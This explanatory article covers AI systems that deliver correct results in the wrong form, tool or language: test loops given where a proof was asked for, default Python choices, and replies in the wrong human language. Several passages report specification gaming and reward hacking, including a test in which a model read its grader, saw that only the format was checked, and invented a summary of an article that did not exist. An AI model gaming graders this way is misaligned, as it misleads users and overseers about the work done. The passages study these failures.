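# When AI systems solve the right problem in the wrong medium

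## What it means to solve a problem in the wrong medium

An AI system solves a problem in the wrong medium when it produces the requested result but uses a form, tool or language that the request ruled out. These systems are mostly large language models (LLMs), which learn to produce text from very large collections of it and now also write code, run programs and operate other software. Someone who asks for a mathematical proof may receive a program that tests many cases, and someone who asks for new low-level code may receive a call to an existing library. Because the result is right, a person or program that checks only the result will not detect the substitution.

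### One request, four outputs

One example is the request "prove that the first n odd numbers sum to n²". Small cases show the pattern: 1 = 1², 1 + 3 = 2², 1 + 3 + 5 = 3². NRICH's *Adding Odd Numbers*, an exercise from a mathematics education website, separates two easily confused questions by asking pupils to predict the sum of the first 100 odd numbers and later asking them to prove that the formula holds for every n.

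A model could answer the request with a short Python program:

```python
total = 0
for n in range(1, 1_000_001):
    total += 2*n - 1
    assert total == n**2
```

The loop adds the odd numbers one at a time and compares the running total with n² at each step. It would stop with an error at the first mismatch, but there is none. The user then knows that the claim holds up to n = 1,000,000, but not whether it holds for n = 1,000,001. Checking cases is still a sensible way to begin. *Algebra example*, a university teaching page, tries the claim on the first three and the first seven odd numbers before starting the proof.

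A model could also return the value for n = 100, which is 10,000. This correctly answers NRICH's earlier question, but it covers only one of the infinitely many cases in the claim.

A proof by induction shows in a few lines that the first n odd numbers add up to n² for every n. For n = 1 the sum is 1, which is 1². If the claim holds for some n, then 1 + 3 + … + (2n − 1) = n². The next odd number is 2n + 1, and adding it gives n² + 2n + 1 = (n + 1)², so the claim also holds for n + 1. Since it holds for 1, it holds for every n. This argument is a derivation, meaning a chain of reasoning that shows why an answer holds. Here the sum is always a square because each new odd number is the difference between one square and the next.

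The last candidate is a theorem in Lean, which Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, describes as both a functional programming language and a proof assistant. A proof assistant is software in which people or models write formal proofs, which are proofs in a language precise enough for a computer to check every step. *A Formal Proof That the Sum of the First n Odd Naturals* (2026), produced by an automated pipeline from ordinary language to Lean, contains a complete version. The theorem covers every natural number n, and its proof is the same induction. One command proves the case n = 0, where the sum is empty. For the next case, a library lemma splits off the last term of the longer sum, and an algebra routine confirms that n² + (2n + 1) equals (n + 1)².

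Which of the four will do depends on the exact request:

| Output | "Prove it" | "Prove it in Lean" | "Prove it so that a school class can follow" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python loop up to a million | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| The value 10,000 for n = 100 | breaks | breaks | breaks |
| Induction in prose | meets | breaks | meets |
| Lean theorem | meets | meets | breaks, for most classes |

### Forty successes and a failure

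A million successful checks may look like proof enough, and for the odd numbers the claim they support happens to be true. Lehman, Leighton and Meyer, in *Propositions*, a chapter of a textbook for computer scientists, give a case where the same kind of evidence misleads. Let p(n) = n² + n + 41, and consider the claim that p(n) is prime for every n from 0 upwards. The first values are 41, 43, 47 and 53, all prime. p(20) = 461 is prime, and so is p(39) = 1601. That makes forty successes in a row. Then

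p(40) = 40² + 40 + 41 = 40 × 41 + 41 = 41² = 1681,

which is not prime. A loop that stopped at n = 39 would have finished as cleanly as the loop for the odd numbers.

Running the loop for longer does not fix this either. Euler conjectured in 1769 that a⁴ + b⁴ + c⁴ = d⁴ has no solution in positive integers. Noam Elkies found one 218 years later, with a = 95,800, b = 217,519, c = 414,560 and d = 422,481. Lehman and colleagues also discuss the claim that 313(x³ + y³) = z³ has no solution in positive integers. It is false too, but its smallest counterexample has more than 1,000 digits, so no program that counts up from 1 will ever reach it.

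Software testing has the same limit, and there it can be quantified. In *AI Coding Benchmarks Need Proofs, Not Just Tests*, Amrollahi, Karimi and colleagues consider a program that fails on a fraction ε of its possible inputs. If a tester draws k inputs at random, the program passes every test with probability (1 − ε)ᵏ. A program that fails on one input in ten thousand would therefore pass a thousand tests about 90.5% of the time. Better-chosen tests are more likely to catch the kinds of fault their designers thought of. But a function that decides whether a number is prime has infinitely many possible inputs, and only a proof can cover them all.

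Computation is sometimes enough, though. One counterexample refutes a claim about all numbers, so Meyer (2005), in lecture slides for a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, fairly labels the machine evaluation of Elkies's four numbers "Proof by computer". A calculation can also settle a claim about finitely many cases if it checks all of them. The loop fails the odd-number request because that request is about every n.

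### Goal and medium

The medium of an output is the form, tool or language in which a system delivers or reaches a result, as distinct from the result itself. A medium requirement is a condition on the medium. Requests state some of these conditions outright, others follow from the context, and a check may enforce one that nobody wrote down. An acceptable output o passes two tests:

accept(o) = goal(o) × medium(o)

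Each factor is 1 if the output passes and 0 if it fails. Because the factors are multiplied, not added, a perfect result cannot make up for a failed medium requirement. A substitution is an output with goal(o) = 1 and medium(o) = 0. If the Python loop comes with the sentence "so the claim is true", it is a substitution, because the claim is true but the user asked for a proof. The bare value 10,000 fails both the goal and the medium requirement.

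Separating the goal from the medium is useful because many graders do so in practice, by checking only the final answer against a stored one. A mathematician might naturally say instead that a request for a proof has no goal apart from the proof, so the loop fails the goal as well.

Medium requirements fall into three kinds. A form requirement specifies what sort of thing the output should be, such as a derivation, a formal proof, a table or a diagram. The odd-number theorem can also be proved with pictures, and *Developing new picture proofs that the sums of the first n odd integers are squares* presents three new proofs of this kind. A tool requirement specifies how the system should reach the result, for example by using an application's menus or by working without a code interpreter (a tool that lets a model write and run programs while it answers). A language requirement specifies the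 programming or human language of the output. A single request can include all three, and then medium(o) is itself a product, with one factor for each requirement. If nothing in a request points to a particular medium, the model uses its default medium.

A system can also use the right medium and miss the goal. In October 2026 OpenAI released 722 mathematics papers, about 290 of them with Lean code. According to Xena's blog post *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), around 38 of those Lean files do not state the main theorem of the paper they accompany. One paper claims a proof of Lech's multiplicity conjecture, open since 1960, but the headline theorem of its Lean code is a corollary from the same paper. OpenAI had never claimed otherwise. *From 67% to 97%* (igorrivin, 2026) reports a test of Aristotle, an automated Lean prover, on 823 problems from a classic analysis textbook. Aristotle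 produced a complete proof that Lean accepted for 97.6% of the problems, but only 67.3% of its formal statements matched the textbook problems.

### Does a Lean theorem count as a proof?

In the table above, the Lean theorem meets a plain request to "prove" something, which some mathematicians and philosophers would dispute. *Can AI truly prove anything?* (Nesterov, 2026) restates the definition David Hilbert gave about a century ago, in which a proof is a sequence of formal statements. Each statement is either an axiom of logic or follows from two earlier ones, a statement A and the statement that A implies the new one. By that standard, the prose induction is informal, and the Lean theorem comes closest to being a proof.

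De Toffoli and Duede argue in *AI's Riemann "proof" is an empty triumph* that a proof has historically been something experts could grasp, share and check for themselves, and that a text no one can follow does not serve that purpose, however reliably a machine has checked it. In *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026), on the blog Proofs and Prompts, the mathematician Benjamin Friedman says he believes results that Lean has verified, but he calls this "basically an appeal to authority" because he has not convinced himself by studying the argument. Filippo Nuccio, who helps maintain Lean's main mathematical library, takes nearly the opposite view in *Formalisation as a concrete manifestation of mathematical understanding* (2026), on the same blog. He holds that formalising mathematics deepens understanding and that this understanding is the content of the resulting code.

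Reliability alone does not seem to decide what mathematicians accept as proof. Tanswell and Berg compare several borderline cases in *The Philosophical Prospects of Large Language Models in the Future of Mathematics*. Mathematicians have largely accepted the computer proof of the four colour theorem, which involves too many cases for any person to check. They have also accepted a computer search showing that a standard Sudoku needs at least 17 clues to have a unique solution. They do not accept the Miller–Rabin test as a proof that a number is prime, even though repeating the test can make the chance of error as small as desired. One proposed explanation is transferability, the idea that a proof should convince an expert who considers only its steps. But Tanswell and Berg point out that the four colour proof may fail that condition too.

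The Python loop and the Lean theorem are both programs, so the dispute is not about code as such. Letovsky (2026), in *Proofs, Programs, and Comprehensibility*, recalls the deep correspondence between proofs and programs that the logicians Haskell Curry and William Howard identified, and notes that one can regard Lean as a programming language. The loop runs on a million numbers, while the theorem contains an argument about all of them.

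This matters little for the odd numbers, since the Lean proof is a few lines long and follows the textbook. It matters much more for something like Anthropic's formal proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which is 13 million lines long according to Xena. It is reasonable to assume by default that a Lean theorem satisfies the word "prove" unless the request or its setting shows that a person needs to follow the argument.

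### How models learn and who grades them

A language model is first pretrained to predict the next piece of text across an enormous collection of writing and code. Whatever is common in that collection becomes likely in the model's output, which is one reason models use certain media by default.

Post-training is everything developers do afterwards to turn this predictor into an assistant. They train it on examples of good answers, people's preferences between answers, and scores for its own attempts, called rewards.

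Reinforcement learning with automatic checks is the part of post-training that matters most for mathematics and code. The model makes many attempts at a problem, a program scores them, and training makes the high-scoring kinds of attempt more likely. *Pessimistic Verification for Open Ended Math Questions* (2025) explains that this typically requires problems with known answers or test cases, and feedback that explicit rules can compute. Such rules can score a number more easily than a page of argument, so the method tends to reward reaching the goal rather than working in the right medium.

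A grader is whatever decides whether an output passes, whether a test suite, a rule, a person or a model. An LLM judge is a language model used as a grader, usually with written criteria. For example, *From Proof to Program* (Fatahi Bayat, Pezeshkpour and Hruschka, 2025) gave GPT-5 pairs of solutions to the same problem in random order and had it pick the one with fewer errors of logic, assumption, strategy and arithmetic. Unlike a comparison of final numbers, this kind of judge can assess a derivation, but it can also misread it.

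A proof assistant such as Lean checks answers much more strictly. Leonardo de Moura, Lean's chief architect, describes a small trusted core that checks proofs (de Moura 2026, in *Lean*), and other programs can check the exported proofs independently. The Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026) presents this as an answer to a bottleneck of trust in mathematics, since no researcher can verify every result personally. A checked proof establishes the statement as written in Lean, but someone still has to compare that statement with the one the user had in mind.

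### Stated, implied, checked

When an output is in the wrong medium, three questions help locate the fault. Did the request state the requirement? If not, did the wording or setting imply it? Did the grader check it? The answers vary independently. "Prove it in Lean" states the required language, while "Prove it" names no form but still implies, to anyone who knows what "prove" means, that a list of examples won't do. Much of what people want from a request is only implied in this way.

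A requirement can also be clear in the prompt but absent from the reward. For example, a prompt may ask for a new GPU kernel, a low-level program that runs on a graphics processor, while the reward depends only on correct numbers and speed, which an existing library can supply. In terms of the formula, the user wants goal(o) × medium(o), but training rewards only goal(o). A substitution then gets the same reward as an acceptable output, and if it is easier to produce, training will tend to favour it. Conversely, if a grader accepts only Lean files and the prompt never mentions Lean, a good prose proof scores zero, which is not evidence that the model ignores instructions.

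The fix depends on where the gap lies. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) makes a similar distinction for reward hacking, its term for finding an effective but unintended way to obtain reward. If the reward is flawed, developers usually have to change what they reward, but if the learning environment leaves a constraint implicit, they have to enforce it. For the odd-number request, they could change the reward by scoring the argument, or enforce the constraint by removing the code interpreter. Removing the interpreter is easier, but a model without one can still list examples by hand. *AI Finds A Way* calls the boundary fuzzy, because rewards and environments jointly specify a task.

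### What a substitution is not

A wrong answer fails the goal, whatever its medium. *Mathematical Proof as a Litmus Test* (2025) shows a proof by a preview version of Gemini 2.5 Pro that assumes its own conclusion, an error that an LLM judge caught. A clearer instruction about form would not have helped, because the output already had the form of a proof.

A formatting slip, such as a missing heading or a final answer outside the box that a script reads, breaks a stated condition but leaves the substance intact. A rough test for telling a formatting slip from a wrong medium is whether someone could repair the output mechanically. Moving a number into a box takes no mathematics, but turning the Python loop into an induction requires finding the argument, which is the work the user asked for.

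Gaming a grader is harder to separate from substitution because the two overlap. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (Nishimura-Gasparian, McCarthy and Lindner, 2026) counts an action as gaming if developers or users did not intend it and an evaluation scores it highly. Every unwanted substitution that a grader scores highly fits that definition, whatever led the model to make it. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes satisfying the literal wording of an objective from exploiting the mechanism that scores it, and deliberate gaming is an example of the second.

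One test by Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues produced evidence of deliberate gaming. Claude Sonnet 3.7 was given a set of tasks, one of which had an empty file in place of its description. The model opened the scoring program, saw that it checked only the format of the submissions, and invented a summary of an article that did not exist. A model that writes a loop when asked for a proof may simply be using its default medium, without trying to game the task.

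Training seems to increase gaming in general. Nishimura-Gasparian and colleagues compared four pairs of models before and after reinforcement learning on reasoning tasks, and found that the rate of gaming rose by 32% to 170% in relative terms. The later models also mentioned the relevant features of the scoring more often, but the researchers could not tell whether these models reasoned about them more or only wrote down what the earlier models had left unsaid. So it is rarely possible to tell from the output alone whether a substitution was deliberate, and even the written reasoning is not conclusive.

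Some changes of medium are harmless or improve the result. *Evaluating Grounded Reasoning by Code-Assisted LLMs for Mathematics* (2025) cites work in which models did better at mathematical problems when they wrote programs instead of intermediate steps in prose. If the user wanted a number and set no condition on how to get it, medium(o) is 1. When a derivation is required, Fatahi Bayat and colleagues still allow a model to use the code interpreter for a determinant or a numerical root, as long as the model supplies the reasoning around it. A proof of the odd-number theorem could likewise include the Python loop to check the formula before the induction starts.

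## How training sets a model's default language

The loop in the odd-number example is in Python, although the request named no programming language. Many language models default to Python for code, and English is a common default for prose. A default is useful when the user has no preference, since the model has to write in some language. But the model substitutes its default when the user needs another language and the request does not indicate it strongly enough.

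### The default as a prior

Bayes's rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, gives a compact description of this. For each medium that a model could use,

p(medium | request) ∝ p(medium) × p(request | medium)

The prior, p(medium), is the probability of a medium before considering how the request is worded. p(request | medium) is the probability that someone who wanted that medium would have worded the request this way. The sign ∝ means "is proportional to". Multiplying the two terms for each medium and dividing each product by the sum of all the products gives the actual probabilities. The formula describes how models tend to behave, whether or not they carry out this calculation internally.

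In an example with invented numbers, a model has a prior probability of 0.9 of writing Python and 0.1 of writing Rust, a language for fast and memory-safe programs. The user says the program has to be fast, a remark three times as likely to come from someone who wants Rust as from someone who wants Python. Rust now has a weight of 0.1 × 3 = 0.3 and Python still has 0.9, so the probability of Rust is 0.3 / 1.2 = 0.25, and the model will still write Python three times out of four.

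| Wording (invented figures) | How many times likelier under Rust | Probability of Rust |
|---|---|---|
| No hint | 1 | 0.10 |
| One hint | 3 | 0.25 |
| Two independent hints | 9 | 0.50 |
| "Write it in Rust" | 1,000 | 0.99 |

The explicit instruction succeeds because its factor of 1,000 is much larger than the 9 to 1 odds in Python's favour. If the prior for Python were 0.999, the same instruction would raise Rust only to about 0.5. The output also depends on how the software uses the probabilities. If it always picks the most likely option, a probability of 0.25 for Rust produces no Rust.

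### Python where another language would fit better

*A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) measured such defaults in eight models, including GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.2-3B. Its three experiments examined which libraries the models chose, which languages they chose, and whether they followed their own recommendations.

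The language experiment used programming tasks from six existing datasets, leaving out any task that named a language. Each model used Python for 90% to 97% of the tasks. The researchers then wrote five project descriptions for which they judged Python a poor fit: a concurrent web server, a cross-platform graphical interface, a low-latency trading platform, a library for parallel processing and a system-level application. Each of the eight models wrote the initial code for each project 100 times. Python was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project, and JavaScript in 8. No model used Rust for any of the projects. Seven of the eight models used Python most often for the trading platform, even though it depends on speed.

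The word "poor" is debatable, because the prompt asked only for initial code, and many programmers would sketch a trading platform in Python before rewriting it. But the descriptions did contain hints like those in the invented example, and they were usually too weak to override the model's default.

The library experiment used 525 Python tasks. For 305 of them, the reference solution did not use NumPy, a library for numerical computing, but the models used it for 192 of those 305. The prompt told the models to use an external library, which could have inflated this figure, although Twist and colleagues found similar preferences when they reworded the instruction. A reference solution is also only one way to do a task, so using NumPy was not necessarily a mistake. These caveats do less to explain why each model used only 32 to 39 distinct libraries across hundreds of varied tasks. The models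 used the data library pandas for 58% of the tasks and never used Polars, a newer library with similar functions.

In the third experiment, the researchers asked the models to list the best languages for the same five projects. Only 7 of the 40 top recommendations matched the language the model used most. The models did not rank Python highly for these projects, and sometimes left it off the list, but wrote it anyway. So the main explanation can't be that the models don't know the alternatives. Asking a model which language it would choose is also a weak check on what it will write.

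### What current coding agents choose

All eight models date from 2024 or earlier, and they answered isolated prompts. A coding agent reads a project's files, edits them and runs the result, so it has much more evidence about the medium than one sentence from a user provides.

Zhu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Precedent or Intent?*, measured how much this evidence affects agents' choices. They asked four agents, running on Claude Sonnet 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Sol, to add a function to a small web application. The study covered six coding conventions, such as whether to return an identifier as a number or a string, and both versions of each passed the same tests. Without existing code to imitate, the agents made the same default choice in 359 of 360 runs. When all the existing files did the opposite, the agents followed them in 359 of 360 runs.

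So agents built on two companies' models can have an almost uniform default and still drop it almost every time to match existing code. They did so partly because the task description asked them to follow that code's conventions. But in four open-source projects, where they received no guidance about the choice, they still copied the neighbouring code's way of handling errors in all 945 runs that passed the tests and that the researchers could classify.

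In the formula, p(request | medium) depends heavily on where the examples appear, not just on how many there are. Three files from the part of the program being extended swayed the agents in 96% of runs, but three files from a parallel part swayed them in only 4%. In one setting, a single example in the right file swayed Claude Sonnet 4.6 in 11 of 15 runs, while two examples in other files of the same part swayed it in none.

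Zhu and colleagues then made every existing file contradict the convention they wanted. With no guidance, the agents used the convention in none of 60 runs. They used it in 38 runs when given a code sample that showed it, and in 59 when given a written rule that it took priority over existing code. These are conventions within a language, so the results do not apply directly to a choice between Python and Rust. They suggest that current agents almost always follow a plainly stated rule, and that showing only an example is less reliable.

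Existing code also appears to widen the choice of libraries. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 sets of changes that agents had proposed to public software projects. The agents imported 3,988 distinct external libraries, far more than the few dozen in the earlier experiments. Only 1.3% of the proposals added a new dependency, so much of the variety probably came from libraries the projects already used.

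The software around a model can have the same effect. The standing instructions of Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, include "Mimic code style, use existing libraries and utilities", according to *how ai coding agents choose your stack* by Amplifying, a company that sells benchmarks to makers of developer tools.

Defaults also change between model generations. *What Fable Actually Chooses*, a study by Amplifying, gave Claude Code requests such as "add caching" in four starter projects, without naming any tool. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote its own code instead of choosing an existing tool in 11% of its picks, and Claude Fable 5 did so in 21.4%. For caching, the share rose from 0% to 57%. This is nearly the reverse of the NumPy result, because the newer model leaves out a dependency that some users would have expected. Amplifying has a commercial interest in how vendors read these figures,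 but it used the same prompts and projects for every model.

Users can also move agents away from popular languages. GitHub's *TypeScript, Python, and the AI feedback loop changing software development* reports that shell scripting grew by 206% in a year in AI-generated projects. GitHub attributes this to people who dislike writing Bash, a common shell language, and now let an agent do it. But the growth rate does not show how large Bash's share is.

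### When the familiar language does the work

A model may use its default language to produce code in the required one. In *Frontier Coding Agents Use Metaprogramming to Adapt to Unfamiliar Programming Languages*, Sharma, Thorat and Chopra (2026) asked six agents to write programs in deliberately strange languages such as Brainfuck, which has very few commands. The strongest agents often wrote a Python program that printed the Brainfuck program, though nobody had suggested it. On one problem, Claude Opus 4.6 first wrote 1,884 bytes of Brainfuck directly and failed. It then wrote a Python program that generated 24,500 bytes of Brainfuck, which passed all six hidden tests.

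Opus 4.6 solved 64 of 80 Brainfuck problems when it wrote Python programs to generate the code, and 27 when it had to write Brainfuck directly. GPT-5.4 fell from 79 to 29. Generators written in JavaScript or Rust kept most of the gain. The task allowed generators, so these solutions were acceptable. They would be substitutions if the user had asked for hand-written code, for example because a person had to maintain it.

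Models often work better in familiar languages, and sometimes generate less text, which is a reason not to treat every default as an arbitrary habit. *The Best Programming Language for Tokenmaxxing* (Wu, Anderson and Guha, 2026) compared five recent models on problems of matched difficulty in Python, Java, Rust and OCaml. The amount of text the agents generated varied greatly by language, partly because they kept writing programs that did not compile in the unfamiliar ones. The study included Rust and OCaml as languages that appear less in pretraining data. Triton, a language for GPU kernels, is also scarce in that data. Clearly telling a model which language to use can override its default, but doesn't make it better at writing that language.

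### Replies in the wrong human language

Researchers call it language confusion when a model answers in a human language other than the one the user wanted. Marchisio, Ko and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating Language Confusion in LLMs*, distinguish three levels. Given a question in Arabic, a model may reply entirely in English, write some lines in English and the rest in Arabic, or use a single English word in an Arabic sentence.

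The Language Confusion Benchmark covers 15 languages in two settings. In the 2,600 monolingual prompts, the user writes in one language and implicitly expects a reply in it. In the 4,500 cross-lingual prompts, the user writes in English and explicitly asks for a reply in another language.

The line-level pass rate is the share of replies in which every line is in the right language, according to an automatic language identifier. The word-level pass rate looks only at replies that passed the line check and asks whether they are also free of stray words. A combined score takes the harmonic mean of the two, which stays low if either is low:

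combined score = 2 × line rate × word rate / (line rate + word rate)

Suppose a model answers 100 Arabic prompts, 99 in English and one in Arabic. Its line-level rate is 1%, but its word-level rate is 100% because only the Arabic reply reached the word check, and it has no stray words. The combined score is about 2%, which properly reflects the failure.

For languages in the Latin alphabet, the word check only finds characters from other scripts, so it can miss a German word in a Spanish line. The researchers also cut replies off at 100 tokens, the short pieces of text that a model produces one at a time, so they would miss any later switch to another language.

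Line-level pass rates from Marchisio and colleagues, in per cent, show how much models of the time differed:

| Model | Reply in the prompt's language | Reply in another language on request |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B Instruct | 48.3 | 38.4 |
| Llama 3 70B Instruct | 46.0 | 30.3 |
| Llama 3.1 70B Instruct | 99.0 | 81.4 |
| Mistral Large | 69.9 | 58.2 |
| GPT-4o | 98.9 | 92.4 |
| Command R+ Refresh | 99.3 | 95.4 |

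The benchmark comes from Cohere, which also makes the Command models. Every model in the table did worse when the user stated the language than when the user wrote in it. This makes sense because an English prompt that says "reply in Korean" has only one phrase pointing to Korean, while all of a Korean prompt does. Command R also passed more often when the instruction stood alone at the start or end of the prompt (about 85%) than when it was part of a longer sentence, such as "Write an essay in Korean" (69%).

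Text in the prompt can also pull a model away from the language it should use. *Output Language Confusion under Multilingual Prompt Contamination* (2026) tested this by placing an irrelevant foreign sentence before factual questions. After a Hindi sentence, Llama-3.1-8B wrote 58% of its replies in Devanagari, the script of Hindi. Exact-match scoring gave an apparent error rate of 0.710. Manual review covered 148 switched replies to questions that the model had answered correctly without the Hindi sentence, and 120 of them gave the right answer in the wrong language. Counting those 120 as correct lowered the error rate to 0.470. The other four models did not make more errors, but they declined to answer more often.

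The remaining errors among the leading models of 2025 were mostly small slips. In *Language Confusion Gate*, Zhang, Huang and colleagues (2025) counted translations with at least one character from an unintended script. For GPT-5-Chat, 0.57% contained stray Chinese or Japanese characters and 0.67% contained stray Latin ones. The corresponding rates were 0.04% and 0.50% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0% and 0.35% for Claude Sonnet 4. The open-weight model Qwen3-235B did much worse, at 2.27% and 5.07%. These rates are not comparable with the earlier pass rates, because the tasks differ and a single stray character counts as a failure.

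A model that is skilled in a language will not necessarily use it. In *When English Isn't the Best Teacher*, Philippy, Guo and colleagues (2026) ran the benchmark on six small models, including versions of Gemma 3 and Qwen3, with four worked examples in each prompt. They found no consistent relation between a model's confusion and how well its performance on other tasks transferred between the same languages.

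### What happens at the switch

The place where a reply first leaves its language is called a confusion point. → 

marks one in this invented reply: "La capital de Francia → is Paris." Marchisio and colleagues found nine such points in 15 Chinese replies by Command R. At these points, the model had on average 3.56 candidate tokens in play, against 1.61 elsewhere, and the probabilities were spread more evenly among them. Nine points are few, but they suggest that switches tend to happen where the model has no clear favourite.

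Nie, Schmid and Schütze (2025), in *Mechanistic Understanding and Mitigation of Language Confusion in English-Centric Large Language Models*, examined the internals of Llama3-8B. They first tested the effect of the switch into English itself. At each confusion point, they replaced one token with the token that a multilingually tuned version of the model would have produced. This raised the line-level pass rate from 36.5% to 68.9%, compared with 96.8% for the tuned version. A single English word therefore causes many of the failures, presumably because it makes the model more likely to continue in English.

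A language model processes text through a stack of layers, and researchers can translate the state of each layer into the tokens it makes most likely. In Llama3-8B, English tokens dominated the early and middle layers even when the model correctly replied in Arabic, Portuguese, Turkish or Chinese. In those replies, tokens of the target language overtook the English ones in the last few layers. Just before a reply switched to English, English tokens remained dominant through the last layers.

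The researchers then looked for the units, called neurons, behind the failure. They compared the original model with the multilingually tuned one and picked the 100 neurons whose influence on the wrong tokens had fallen most. Setting these to zero raised the share of lines in the right language from 35.7% to 77.8%, with little change on two general language tasks. Choosing the neurons that appeared most often at confusion points did not help.

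Nie and colleagues describe the result as on par with multilingual tuning for most languages, but on their averages the tuned model got 98.0% of lines right, while the edited one got only 40.3% in Korean and about 50% in Japanese. The method also needs the tuned model to find the neurons, so anyone able to apply it could use the tuned model instead. The experiment is more valuable as evidence about where the failure occurs than as a fix.

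### Which repairs work

Adding other languages to post-training is the best-supported fix. Marchisio and colleagues took the base version of Command R, before any post-training, and trained it on example answers. When the examples were all in English, 77.8% of its monolingual replies passed the line check, compared with 98.3% when 10% of the examples were in other languages. When asked to reply in another language, both versions passed about 78% of the time.

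Worked examples in the prompt have mixed effects. Adding one example raised the finished Command R's score from 68.1% to 82.9% in the cross-lingual setting but lowered it from 98.6% to 68.3% in the monolingual one. The example was in a different language from the task, which may have affected which language the model replied in.

Another approach is to change how the model chooses tokens, for example by lowering the temperature, which controls how often it picks less likely ones. This helped Command R, whose word-level pass rate was 97.2% at a temperature of 0 and 86.5% at 1. A lower temperature cannot help when a token in the wrong language already ranks first. Zhang and colleagues found that this happened at 56.74% of confusion points in Qwen3-8B, though a token in the right language was among the top three 99.29% of the time.

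Their Language Confusion Gate uses this. A small network takes the model's final internal state as input, predicts which families of script may come next, and blocks tokens from the others. On a translation benchmark, it cut the share of Qwen3-30B replies containing stray Latin characters from 4.4% to 0.4%, and the share containing stray Chinese or Japanese characters from 1.0% to zero. Because the gate sorts tokens by script, it cannot keep English out of a Spanish reply.

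A stricter filter would also exclude text that mixes languages for good reason, such as a Chinese answer about programming that needs English keywords, or a language lesson. *TLPO* (2026), which trains models against language confusion one token at a time, therefore scores English twice, once as neutral and once as an error. *Language-Aware Token Boosting* (2026), which needs no further training, measures confusion separately by token, line and whole reply. How serious language confusion appears depends partly on these choices.

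### Reasoning in another language

Reasoning models write out intermediate steps before they answer, and these steps may be in a different language from the question. The best-known early case is DeepSeek-R1, released by the Chinese company DeepSeek in January 2025. Zhang and colleagues recount that the model mixed languages noticeably during training. DeepSeek introduced a language-consistency reward to keep the model to one language, and performance dropped measurably.

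DeepSeek now rewarded the medium as well as the goal. Zhang and colleagues explain the resulting drop in performance by citing research in which models reasoned less well in languages with little training data. If only the final answer earns reward, a model benefits from reasoning in whichever language works best. Zhang and colleagues also cite researchers who trained a system to predict when mixing English and Chinese would help.

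The language of the reasoning matters to users when they ask for the reasoning itself, as when a pupil asks for a derivation in Thai.

### Is pretraining the cause?

For human languages, one can test whether pretraining data set the default by comparing models before and after post-training. Marchisio and colleagues did so for instruction tuning, the stage that teaches a model to follow requests. These are their monolingual line-level pass rates, averaged over Arabic, Hindi, Japanese, Korean, Vietnamese and Chinese:

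| Model | Before instruction tuning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 70B | 98.5% | 6.0% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.7% | 12.1% |
| Command R | 85.9% | 99.6% |
| Command R+ | 78.4% | 99.2% |

Pretraining alone did not set the Llama models' default, or they would have answered in English from the start. They kept to the user's language until instruction tuning shifted them towards English, whereas tuning made the Command models more likely to reply in the user's language. A high score before tuning shows that a model did not yet default to English, but not that its replies were useful, since a base model mostly continues text and may translate a question instead of answering it.

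The Command R experiment supports the same conclusion, because all its versions started from one base model. Training on English-only examples lowered the monolingual pass rate from 86.2% to 77.8%, and further English-only preference training lowered it to 74.3%. English-only tuning can therefore push a model towards English, but something else about Llama's training or data must account for its much larger drop.

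Post-training also affects how often a model follows a stated language requirement. Without examples in the prompt, the base version of Command R followed a request to reply in another language 1.1% of the time, compared with 78.3% after English-only tuning. The same tuning made the model worse at picking up a language that was only implied.

Pretraining still leaves traces. English dominates the middle layers of Llama3-8B even when the model replies in another language. Zhang and colleagues found a related imbalance in how models score candidate tokens. Each token has a vector of numbers, and a longer vector can give it a higher score regardless of context. In Qwen3-8B, 10.74% of Chinese and Japanese tokens and 4.61% of Latin ones had vectors in the longest 5%, compared with 0.14% of tokens from less common languages. Differences in the amount of training data could explain this imbalance,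 but not confusion between English and Chinese, which both have long vectors. The measurements also come from finished models, so they don't show when in training the imbalance arose.

A result from unlearning, which is training meant to remove particular knowledge, suggests how the two stages interact. In *Uncovering the Potential Risks in Unlearning* (2025), Qwen2 answered mostly in Chinese after unlearning in English only, whatever the language of the question. Llama 2, whose training centred on English, did not switch. One plausible reading is that the later training suppressed English in Qwen2, and the model fell back on the next strongest language from its earlier training.

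For programming languages, the evidence is less direct because developers seldom disclose how much of each language their training data contains. Twist and colleagues point out that Python became the language with the most contributors on GitHub only in 2024, so models trained on an even sample of GitHub should produce a more balanced mix of languages than they do. They suspect that developers either favour Python when they assemble the data or encourage it in post-training. Favouring Python in the data would still be a pretraining cause, so their argument is stronger evidence against models simply copying GitHub's proportions than against pretraining as the source of the preference. The number of contributors is also only a rough guide to the amount of code.

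Differences between companies' models are hard to explain by public code alone. *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?* (Catal, Wolf and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models choose cloud services from their own developer or its close partner more often than three unaffiliated models do. Six of the ten affiliated models did, by statistically significant margins of up to 18.8 percentage points. The gap reached 39.2 points when models worked as agents. The study does not identify the cause, which could be company-specific documents in pretraining or examples in post-training.

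The change that Amplifying measured is similarly ambiguous. Redis, the usual caching tool, has existed since 2009, so Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Claude Fable 5 both had ample chance to learn about it. They differed only in how readily they did without it. Fable 5 and Opus 4.8, whose training data end in the same month, wrote their own code at nearly the same rate, which is consistent with a cause in the training data. But the same company released both models at about the same time, and they may share much of their post-training, which could also explain the similarity. To separate the two explanations for code, someone would have to give the same open-ended tasks to a model before and after post-training, as Marchisio and colleagues did for human languages. Twist and colleagues did not make that comparison.

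## A computed answer where a derivation was asked for

A model with a code interpreter can find a mathematical answer without deriving it, by writing a program that tries candidates until one fits. If the user wanted a derivation, the model may return a correct number with an explanation that doesn't show why it is right.

### From a search to an answer

*Exploring Extrinsic and Intrinsic Properties for Effective Reasoning with Code Interpreter* (Payoungkhamdee, Laosaengpha and colleagues, 2026) describes how a model uses a code interpreter. On its first turn, the model writes some reasoning and some code, usually in Python. The interpreter runs the code, and the output is added to the text that the model continues from. The model then writes more reasoning, and perhaps more code, until it states a final answer.

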